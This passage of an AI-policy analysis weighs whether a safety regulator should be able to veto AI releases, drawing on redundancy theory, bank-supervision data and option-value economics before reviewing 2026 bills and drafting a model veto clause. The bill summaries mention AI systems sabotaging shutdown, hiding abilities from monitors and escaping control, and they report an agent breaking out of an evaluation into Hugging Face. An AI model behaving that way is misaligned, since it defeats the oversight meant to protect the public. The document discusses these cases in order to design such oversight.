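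In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) examined how an agency's structure affects its reliability, building on Martin Landau's work on redundancy in administration. Landau started from the idea that an organisation can be more reliable than its parts if one part can make up for another's failure. Morton Thiokol was supposed to guard against NASA's errors but gave way to it, even though it had the relevant evidence. A regulator whose budget or leadership depends on the body it is meant to check could do the same.

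### When each body leaves the work to the other

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect someone else to do the job. Psychologists call it the bystander effect. A safety body might skip an expensive test because it expects the medical regulator to examine the product, while the medical regulator assumes that the safety body has already checked for serious problems.

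If each body in the example comes to miss 30% of dangerous systems instead of 20%, there are 9 false approvals, still far fewer than the 20 that one careful body makes. At 40% there are 16. The veto no longer reduces false approvals once each body misses about 45%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2. It stops being worthwhile well before then. At 40% it prevents 4 false approvals but adds 81 false refusals, so a false approval would have to be about 20 times as harmful as a false refusal to justify the veto.

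These figures assume that the bodies miss more dangerous systems but approve no more of the safe ones. They might instead become more lenient about everything. If each body missed 45% of dangerous systems but refused only 5% of safe ones, about 20 dangerous systems would be approved and 88 safe ones refused. That is nearly the same as for one careful body, but the country would be paying for two.

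Shared tests and shirking do more damage together, though neither would look serious on its own. If the bodies share half their judgments and each misses 30% of dangerous systems, they approve 19.5 of every 100 such systems, and the gain from the veto almost disappears.

Sagan called his third mechanism overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks. Developers might submit dangerous systems more often because they expect two bodies to catch them. But they would have to submit 500 dangerous systems instead of 100 before two careful bodies let through as many as one did. Overcompensation therefore seems the least worrying of the three mechanisms for AI, unless a government relaxes other protections at the same time.

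Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, put all three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a site that keeps hiring guards. With common-mode errors, in the form of infiltrators, security improved at first but declined before reaching the intended level. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself but left the site more exposed to infiltrators. These problems arose partly because managers hired guards without adding the capacity to supervise them.

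The simulation shows what follows if Sagan's mechanisms work as described, but not how strong they are at a real site, let alone between two regulators. *Redundancy and Reliability* has the same limitation because it is a mathematical model. In that model, free-riding makes a larger team less reliable, even if the extra members cost nothing.

Sagan's critics accept the mechanisms but dispute their importance. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance but pointed out that having more guards also allows a two-person rule, under which nobody can do anything sensitive alone. A second regulator can help in the same way if it checks the first one's work as well as the AI system. Officials who know another body will read their test report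 have a reason to write it carefully, so a second regulator could help the first miss fewer dangerous systems.

### Two supervisors for the same banks

There is little evidence on how two real regulators judge the same firms. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) provides some from American banking. Banks with a state charter have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns examining most of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Both use the 1-to-5 scale that Washington Mutual's supervisors argued over.

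A set schedule determines whether a federal or state examiner visits a bank next, so the bank cannot choose the more lenient one, and a federal examiner is no more likely than a state examiner to arrive in a bad year. If ratings regularly worsen when the federal examiner visits, the examiner is the likely reason. Agarwal and colleagues tracked these ratings from 1996 to 2010.

| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
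|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The average bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal visit and better after a state one. The difference was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Federal and state examiners made different decisions under identical rules, so the simplifying assumption that two bodies make the same mistakes at the same rates may not hold for real agencies.

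Agarwal and colleagues also found that state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they wanted to protect jobs and lending. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. The researchers found no sign that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them.

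The 1994 law is also close to a test of a veto. Before the change, federal and state supervisors examined a bank together, and afterwards they alternated. Agarwal and colleagues compared the affected banks with similar federally chartered ones over the eight quarters before and after each bank began the rotation. The affected banks got better ratings and held slightly less capital. The researchers assume that the stricter supervisor's view had usually won in the joint examinations. If so, the change resembles a move from a rule under which either body can object to one under which a single body decides, which by the arithmetic should make ratings more lenient.

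It is harder to say whether the stricter supervisor was right. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was larger by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, the bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later. But a problem bank is one that supervisors rate 4 or 5, so both the warning and the outcome depend on supervisors' ratings. States with lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, which is better evidence, but those states may have differed in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues say that interpreting these patterns as cause and effect would require further assumptions.

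They found no drop in lending growth after federal visits. This suggests the stricter supervisor's extra objections did little harm, at least in the short run and among these mostly small banks.

According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, state supervisors objected to some of the study's data and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the supervisors being compared. CSBS (2012), the state supervisors' association, sent the researchers comments on the working paper. The figures changed between versions. American Banker reported that the FDIC made 65% of the downgrades of the banks it shared with the states, while the 2013 manuscript has 60%, but the federal side is clearly stricter on either figure.

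The finding about unemployment is the most troubling for AI, because the second regulator was least strict when banks were most likely to be in trouble. A sector regulator with close ties to its industry might likewise hesitate to stop the trading agents during a slump, when the firms using them could least afford to switch them off. For Europe's banks, Agarwal and colleagues recommended tripwires, which are conditions fixed in advance that let the more distant supervisor step in, especially in bad times and at large banks.

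## When the harm cannot be undone

When regulators wrongly refuse an AI system, the company can usually release it later, but some systems they wrongly approve can do damage that nobody can repair. The break-even ratio between these two mistakes treats each refusal as final, so it leaves out the value of being able to decide again with better information. Economists worked out in the 1970s when that value is large enough to justify waiting, and their answer supports a veto over only some AI releases.

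### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied projects that permanently destroy something. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. This method leaves out the chance that planners will learn more next year, which they can use only if the forest is still there.

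According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the argument holds only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting brings information. The *quasi-option value* is the extra value of being able to wait, compared with the better of the two immediate choices, going ahead or giving up the project for good.

Suppose a company wants to release an AI system that brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that its release causes a permanent loss of 30. Waiting one period reveals whether the system is dangerous. The regulator has three choices:

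1. Releasing now brings 1 + 1 = 2 in benefits, minus an expected loss of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. It is worth 0.5.
2. Never releasing is worth 0.
3. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit. There is a 95% chance that the system proves safe and brings 1 in the second period, and otherwise it stays off the market. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

A regulator who compared only releasing the system now with never releasing it would release it now, because 0.5 is more than 0. Waiting is better than either, with an expected value of 0.95, so its quasi-option value is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

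Now suppose the company can withdraw the system after one period, and a dangerous system causes a loss of only 2 before then. Releasing now brings 1 in the first period, minus an expected loss of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. In the second period the company keeps the system running only if it is safe, which adds an expected 0.95. The total is 1 − 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.85, almost twice the value of waiting.

Being able to withdraw a system is valuable only if someone can do it before most of the harm has happened. If a dangerous system could do its full damage of 30 in the first period, for instance by helping someone start an epidemic, releasing it now would be worth 1 − 1.5 + 0.95 = 0.45, and waiting would again be best.

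Few studies have measured this value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of delaying a year to learn more came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result carries over to AI, so a safety body would have to justify waiting separately for each model.

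### How reversible AI decisions are

A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. How reversible a decision is depends on whether its effects would fade once people stopped causing them and whether anyone could reverse them by trying. By that standard, four common decisions about AI can be ranked from hardest to easiest to undo.

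#### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, people can make copies and remove the safeguards. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

Even so, some of the danger may fade. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to thieves as companies repair those flaws, but a model that explains how to modify a virus may stay dangerous for decades. Refusing a model also prevents much less harm if people can download an equally capable one from another country.

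#### Giving a model wide tool access

A model with tools can send payments, change files or run code. The developer or customer can remove the tools in seconds, but that does not reverse what the model has already done. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that are hard to hand over to AI, gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade.

The firm can make many of these actions easier to undo. A bank could hold large payments for a day, keep backups of every file that an agent changes, and require a person to approve trades above a limit. The trading agents would then be less useful, since they need to act quickly, but a mistake would do less damage.

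#### Offering a model as a service

If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But customers keep whatever they learned from it, including any instructions for making a weapon. Switching it off can also become harder over time, for example when hospitals that use it let their older prescription checks lapse.

#### Running a limited trial

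A trial restricts who can use the system and for how long. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI fully, wait, or pay for a pilot. If the firm waits, it keeps its choices open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot lets it learn this without a full commitment. The paper warns that a later choice counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to make it, the possible loss is limited, and a real decision remains. A hospital that dismissed its pharmacists at the start of a trial would not meet these conditions.

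The same idea works for regulators when only use can reveal a danger. If waiting for a period taught nobody anything about the earlier system that may cause a permanent loss of 30, releasing it for the second period alone would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The regulator would still refuse it, so waiting would be worth 0. A trial with a tenth of the users might have a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the possible loss. It would then be worth 0.1 − 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a full release.

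This works only if a smaller trial means a smaller loss. One malicious user may be enough to start an epidemic, so a trial of the medical assistant would need to select and identify its users as well as limit their number.

### Sunstein's two precautionary principles

The American law professor Cass Sunstein turned the option argument into a rule for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should forgo some social benefits now to keep the option of preventing the harm later. In the two-period example, the regulator gives up 1 in benefits to keep the right to refuse a dangerous system in the second period.

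His second rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. It can apply even if nothing is left to learn. An AI release may fall under either principle or both. For example, a leak of one person's medical records is irreversible but not catastrophic, while a week-long failure of the payment system could be catastrophic even if the country recovers.

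It is harder to decide how far to go to avoid the worst case when nobody can estimate how likely it is. Economists call unknown probabilities of this kind *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished them from measurable risks in 1921. One response is the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare argues for applying this rule to AI, on the grounds that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can measure the costs and benefits.

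Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, is more cautious about maximin. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it made sense under three conditions: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about what the safer option gives up, and the riskier option could have an unacceptable outcome. Sunstein thinks the second condition usually fails in real disputes. He believes that removing every worst case from AI would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

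He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society loses by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. The answers can support refusing to let a developer publish a model's weights. If the developer can offer the same model as a service, most customers still get its benefits, and society mainly loses the ability to run it privately and study or change it freely. The loss could be much larger for the banks' code scanner.

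A regulator may also be able to decide with only a rough range of probabilities. In the two-period example with the permanent loss, waiting is better than releasing now if the chance of danger is above 1 in 29, or about 3.4%. A regulator who knows only that the chance is between 4% and 30% should therefore wait. A range of 1% to 5% includes that threshold, so the regulator has to narrow the range or fall back on Sunstein's two questions.

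### Four objections to a veto

#### Delay has permanent costs too

Waiting can also cause permanent harm, as when a patient dies while a regulator is still studying the medical assistant. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where acting early commits money that cannot be recovered, but waiting allows irreversible warming. In the two-period example, releasing now would be better if waiting also caused a permanent loss of more than 0.45.

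A related technical objection comes from *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, which finds that the case for keeping options open fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A poor country with urgent medical needs might reasonably be that unwilling to forgo a diagnostic system now. The paper also finds that the case holds more widely than economists had recognised.

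Defenders of a veto can answer that much of the loss from delay is temporary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and making stronger models. In one schedule, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for the first seven and a half months. Customers lose about half the value of its AI services over two years but only 4.1% over five years, because full service returns once the stronger models are ready. These figures come from a scenario built on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they measure the value of services without counting lives lost.

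The reply is therefore strong for a delayed shopping assistant but weaker for a medical one. It also depends on the delay ending. The option argument assumes that benefits are lost for only one period, and the actual loss stays closer to that if the veto expires unless the safety body gives reasons for renewing it.

#### Refusal can be the dangerous choice

In the opening dispute over the banks' cyber model, refusing access leaves flaws open to criminals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that criminals strike during the first period and cause a permanent loss of 6, which the tool would have prevented. This expected loss of 0.6 reduces the value of waiting from 0.95 to 0.35. Releasing the tool now, which is worth 0.5, becomes the better choice even though the tool may itself be dangerous.

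Maximin is little help here, because both options have terrible worst cases. Sunstein argues more generally that precautions against one worst-case scenario can create new risks, some of them just as uncertain.

The best answer is for regulators to let selected defenders use the tool as a service, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5, while refusing to let anyone publish its weights. This would give defenders much of the benefit and make the model harder for thieves to obtain. But any selection leaves some defenders out, and a small hospital may need the tool more than a large bank does. Whoever holds the veto should therefore have a legal duty to consider the danger of refusing. The Environmental Protection Agency had no such duty when it blocked the Virginia reservoir.

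#### Tiny probabilities of vast loss could justify any veto

Even a tiny probability of harm gives a large expected loss if the possible loss is large enough. In the example, if the chance of danger is one in a million, waiting is better than releasing now when the loss is more than about a million times the benefit of one period. Someone who wants to stop a system can always name a loss that large, such as human extinction.

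*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how strong this effect can be. In one of its calculations, the parameter that limits the long-run risk of extinction is set at 0.000001, which makes the risk seem almost negligible. An ideal planner would still give up a substantial share of society's consumption to remove the risk, particularly if AI made the economy grow quickly and the planner cared a lot about the future.

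The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would count only realistic threats. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. A statute can avoid this problem by requiring evidence instead of a probability estimate. A safety body might have to show that the model did something in testing that an attacker would need, such as correcting a failed laboratory procedure. This would still leave out dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

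Under the option argument, waiting is valuable because the regulator may learn something that changes the decision. But a few months of testing cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million danger from no danger. A safety body that wants to refuse a system because of so remote a danger is in effect asking for a permanent ban, so it has to compare the remote chance that the system causes a disaster with the remote chance that it prevents one.

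#### Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to learn

The example assumed perfect information after one period, but real testers make mistakes. Suppose they miss 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, like the regulators in the invented group of 1,000. Waiting brings an expected 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 from safe systems that pass. A dangerous system that passes brings 1 in benefit and 30 in loss, which reduces the expected value by 0.05 × 0.2 × 29 = 0.29. Waiting is worth about 0.57, only slightly more than releasing now. If the testers miss more than about 24% of dangerous systems, releasing now is better.

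Waiting without learning can even increase the danger. In Gan's model, a month's pause in development has this value:

*Value of a month = safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of standing still*

*Cumulative hazard* measures the danger by adding up the monthly chances of catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so the scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Pausing for a month at the start lowers this by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. The first term is the reduction due to research done during the pause, and the second is the danger from existing models, which keep running. If researchers learn nothing, the first term is zero and the pause only adds danger.

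Timing also matters. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. For a pause with only the usual amount of safety research, each extra month does more harm than good from about month 16, because by then the current model is dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Gan's pause stops development rather than release, but a release veto also leaves older models in use. If the new model has better safeguards than the old one, an idle delay keeps people on the more dangerous one.

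Some facts about a system also emerge only when people use it. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that the original 1974 argument by Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the project went ahead. Laboratory testers may well discover that a model knows too much about viruses, but they are less likely to discover how forty firms' trading agents behave together in a real market.

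*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both learning by waiting and learning by doing. It favours an adaptive speed limit, which lets a technology spread further as evidence about its dangers comes in. With hindsight, it judges the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature, partly because later systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. The lack of significant harm is weak evidence about how large the risk was, since a 5% chance of harm leads to no harm 19 times out of 20.

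Supporters of a veto can accept most of this objection and require the safety body to state what it intends to find out, how, and by when. The body must also have the money and access to do the work. CAISI's small budget would not support many such studies, and AISI could not have done them on American models while the US government was blocking its access. If no test could change the decision, delay has no option value, and the regulators should decide using what they already know.

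### Choosing a rule

Irreversible harm justifies a veto over release when the harm would be large, nobody could stop most of it after release, and regulators would probably learn something from the delay. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities is the clearest case, but most other releases need lighter rules.

| Decision | Rule that fits | If the bodies miss the deadline |
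|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of a model that has shown dangerous abilities | Safety body's veto, with disputes going to a final-decision body | The weights stay unpublished |
| Giving a model wide tool access | Sector regulator leads; the safety body can ask for limits on actions that nobody can reverse | Access goes ahead within the limits already in force |
| Offering a model as a service | No veto in most cases; regulators can suspend the service quickly | The service goes ahead |
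| Running a limited trial | Sector regulator decides after hearing the safety body | The trial goes ahead and stops on its fixed date |

The table has exceptions. A service that could help someone start an epidemic should be treated like published weights, because switching off the service would not stop the virus. A trial should be treated the same way if a single user could cause most of the harm.

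The option argument gives much less support to a veto over enforcement. A regulator can usually lift a suspension if the danger turns out to be small, so stopping a system keeps more choices open than leaving it running. The exception is a system people depend on, such as the hospitals' prescription checker.

A veto is also the wrong tool when safety requires fast action. Suppose criminals find a way around the medical assistant's safeguards on a Friday evening, and the developer has a repaired version ready an hour later. If every new version legally needs the safety body's consent, the faulty one may stay in use all weekend. The same problem arises when a bank needs a code scanner during an attack, or when an exchange has to halt the trading agents while prices are falling. In these cases one named body, or the developer if the action is a repair, should be able to act at once and should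 tell the other regulators immediately. Those regulators can review the action within days, and emergency access or a suspension should expire unless they confirm it.

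## Writing and testing a veto clause for AI

A safety body can stop a release only if a statute gives it that power, and the wording determines how useful the power is. The drafter must settle who holds the veto, which decisions it covers, what evidence triggers it and who has the burden of proof. The drafter must also decide how long an order lasts, who can override it, what happens if nobody decides in time, how to handle secret evidence and what to publish. American and British politicians proposed several versions of such a clause in 2026. None had become law by the start of December, but a drafter can borrow from them and learn from their gaps.

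### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the order itself, since the government would have no switch of its own.

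The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security can issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from its monitors, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Breaking the rules can cost a company $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order can cost $20 million a day.

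This power cannot stop a release, because the incident must already have happened. If the medical assistant helped someone modify a virus, Homeland Security would probably have to wait until ten people had died, and switching the assistant off would not end the epidemic.

The bill may also miss incidents that start in a test. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not cover the breach. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing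 in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. But they would also have to show that the bill applies to a model nobody outside the company could use. A drafter could avoid both arguments by excluding only what stays inside the test environment and covering any model a company runs, whether or not it sells access.

The revenue test could create a similar gap for new models. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so a literal reading of the test might leave its developer outside the law for that model when the least is known about it. The secretary must update the definitions every year and could close this gap by rule.

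Sector regulators have no part in the process. Homeland Security would not have to ask the medical regulator before switching off the assistant that 200 hospitals use to check prescriptions. The bill requires the order to be proportionate to the incident, but not to the harm of losing the system. Officials must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the general rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for individual orders. If the medical regulator wanted the assistant off and Homeland Security did not, the regulator could still use its existing powers.

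### The FRONTIER Act and other proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put a more detailed text before the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyber attack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Because the bill covers internal use, Commerce could act on a model still in testing if it found such a risk.

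The secretary could start with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed after a new finding. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on the provisional order, and Commerce then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the secretary has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The bill does not allow a second provisional order on the same facts.

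The FRONTIER Act has an unusually strict rule that nobody in the federal government outside Commerce, not even the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The medical regulator could still withdraw the medical assistant for getting doses wrong, but it could not act on a fear of an epidemic if Commerce disagreed. On this one subject, Commerce could block enforcement by doing nothing, which would have much the same effect as the veto in section 3I.

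Financial regulators would keep their powers over the trading agents. A market crash does not fit any of the bill's three kinds of catastrophe, and the bill's definition of property damage excludes falls in share value.

Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November that would create an Office of AI Security and let federal officials order corrections. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would also let states keep stricter laws, and that no bill text had followed a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer also released an outline in November, for a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority. Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal of the same name, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For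 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes as a testing process led by NIST. Whether a sector regulator's objection would count depends on the exact wording of the bill, which an outline does not provide.

All these bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses, but Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the president is a Republican.

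Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could halt one, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill's thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. A judge is harder to lobby than a minister, but has no laboratory to test the model and depends on the evidence the two sides bring. Anthropic told Politico that it has promoted these policies since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A drafter should check whether Commerce could halt a model while the judge considers the case, because Anthropic is proposing limits on a power that officials could use against it.

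The Commons business committee wants the broadest powers. Its proposed regulator could make developers submit their safety claims to independent checks. It could also halt high-risk training or tests, postpone or ban a release, and take a service offline if nobody can control its risks. The committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Society for Computers & Law describes no time limits for these orders and no rule for when the FCA or another sector regulator objects.

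| Proposal | Who can stop a model | When | For how long | If a sector regulator disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Homeland Security | After an incident outside testing | No limit in the bill | It has no role, but keeps its existing powers |
| **FRONTIER Act, as introduced** | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | It cannot act on that risk, but can act on other grounds |
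| **Anthropic's draft** | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent danger on a similar scale | No period reported | It cannot halt a model |
| **Commons committee** | A new regulator | When a model breaches limits that ministers set | No period reported | No rule reported |

### Choosing the terms

#### Who holds the veto, and over what

The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to a politician, the commerce secretary, who must consult the under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. Voters can hold a politician responsible for the choice between danger and benefit, but companies can also lobby one, and the Commerce Department exists partly to help companies grow. A safety body understands the tests better but may give too little weight to the benefits lost through a refusal.

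A drafter can have ministers set the standard in advance, let the safety body impose a short hold, and require an independent panel to decide on any longer one. If Parliament wanted AISI to remain purely a testing body, the separate regulator that the Commons committee proposes could order the short hold instead, using AISI's evidence.

The veto should cover only releases that could cause irreversible harm, because a clause that covered every change to a model would send the safety body more notices than it could handle. The FRONTIER Act usefully allows an order to apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, so the decision-maker can keep a model from the public without taking it away from defenders.

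#### Evidence and the burden of proof

An incident is the clearest trigger for a veto, but it comes too late. A test result comes earlier, but testers may not have thought of the right test. A general power to act on expert judgement can catch dangers that nobody predicted, but it is the easiest to abuse. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order if Commerce has published methods for making one. Unfortunately, this means a secretary who publishes no methods need not prepare an assessment.

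The law could make the developer prove that a model is safe, or the safety body prove that it is dangerous. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal puts more of the work on developers. They could not deploy a model above a computing threshold unless they took part in government testing and handed over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order.

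It makes sense to split the burden, because the developer has the information and the safety body wants to impose a hold. The developer should have to provide access and answer questions, and the safety body should have to justify the hold. If the developer then repairs the fault, the safety body should have to show that the repair does not work.

The drafter also needs to specify what the safety body has to prove. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A safety body that must show a disaster is "more likely than not" will lose, even if the possible loss easily justifies waiting. It should instead have to show that the model more likely than not has the dangerous ability. The word "imminent" needs similar care, because stolen or published weights might cause the most damage years later. The FRONTIER Act requires a "present or impending" risk, and a court would have to decide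 whether a risk that exists today qualifies if the harm would come much later.

#### Time limits and silence

An order without an end date, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, stays in force until someone has the time and courage to lift it, but if orders always expire, a developer can wait them out. Renewal after a new finding, as in the FRONTIER Act, avoids both problems if officials actually reassess the danger. The safety body should repeat its tests each time, but it shouldn't need evidence of a new danger, since a model that could help make a weapon in March can probably still do so in June.

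The American proposals treat a regulator's failure to answer in opposite ways. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused and the system stays off. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that under the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026, the evaluator cannot block a model, and the developer may release it once the deadline passes. A drafter can avoid both extremes by making the default depend on whether the harm would be reversible.

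#### Overrides, secrets and publication

Allowing ministers to override the panel publicly is a reasonable compromise, as long as they publish their reasons and a list of their contacts with the developer. If they could do so privately, the developer would have little reason to argue its case before the panel. Banning overrides altogether would leave elected leaders no way to correct a serious mistake except by changing the law. Courts should check whether the panel followed the law and considered the evidence, without repeating the tests themselves.

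Evidence about a model may reveal an unrepaired flaw or a source that an intelligence agency wants to protect. The FRONTIER Act makes Commerce show the developer everything it relied on. This is fair to the developer, but officials might leave out their best evidence to keep it secret. British courts sometimes use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see secret material and argue for someone who cannot see it. They can rarely discuss that material with the person they represent, which would be a handicap here because the developer's engineers are the most likely to spot a mistake. A panel should therefore give the developer as full a summary as it safely can.

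The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress about each order but does not require publication. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift them, and to explain any redactions. Provisional orders go only to congressional committees, within three days. A drafter could go a little further and require the existence of every hold to be published immediately, with the reasons published once the panel decides.

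### An illustrative clause

No government has proposed the following clause, and its time limits are examples.

1. A developer must notify the safety body at least 30 days before it releases a frontier model, gives a new group access to one, or publishes its weights. The safety body must inform the affected sector regulators the same day.
2. Within 14 days of the notice, the safety body and any sector regulator that wants to take part must record their findings before seeing each other's.
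3. The safety body may hold all or part of the release for 21 days. It must have reasonable grounds to believe that the model has a dangerous ability on a list set by ministers, that switching it off later would not undo the harm, and that no narrower measure is enough. It must consider the harm the hold would cause.
4. The safety body must give its reasons and evidence to the developer and the sector regulators within two days of the hold. They may object, and propose narrower access, within seven.
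5. If anyone objects, a panel independent of the regulators must confirm, narrow or end the hold within the 21 days. The safety body must show that the conditions for a hold are more likely than not to be met. The panel may ignore evidence that a party delivers late. If nobody objects, the safety body may confirm the hold itself.
6. If nobody has confirmed the hold after 21 days, it ends, except that weights stay unpublished until the panel decides.
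7. A confirmed hold lasts 60 days. The panel may renew it for up to 60 days at a time if new tests show that the conditions are still met.
8. The developer or a regulator may appeal to a court within seven days of a decision. The hold continues unless the court suspends it. Ministers may end a hold only by a published order that gives their reasons and lists their contacts with the developer.
9. The panel must publish its decision within seven days, leaving out only what would help an attacker or expose a secret source. A special advocate may see evidence that the developer cannot.
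10. A sector regulator may still restrict a model under its own law. A developer may release an urgent repair without waiting, but must tell the regulators the same day.

This clause covers only cases in which a safety body wants to stop a release. A full statute would also need to let the panel replace conflicting orders with a single order, and assign a regulator to cases that each had left to the others.

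### The banks' dispute, day by day

The opening dispute shows how the clause would work in practice. All the dates, in 2027, and the test results are illustrative.

- **1 March:** The developer gives notice that forty banks will get its code-scanning model on 31 March. The safety body informs the banks' regulator.
- **15 March:** Both bodies record their findings. In the safety body's tests, the model turned 6 of 20 unrepaired flaws in banking software into working attacks. The banks' regulator estimates that banks with the model could repair their worst flaws in three months instead of a year.
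- **22 March:** The safety body orders a hold. It argues that thieves could get in through one careless bank, and would keep whatever flaws they found after the developer cut them off.
- **24 March:** The safety body hands over its evidence. Two of the attacks would also work against other companies, so only the panel and a special advocate see the details.
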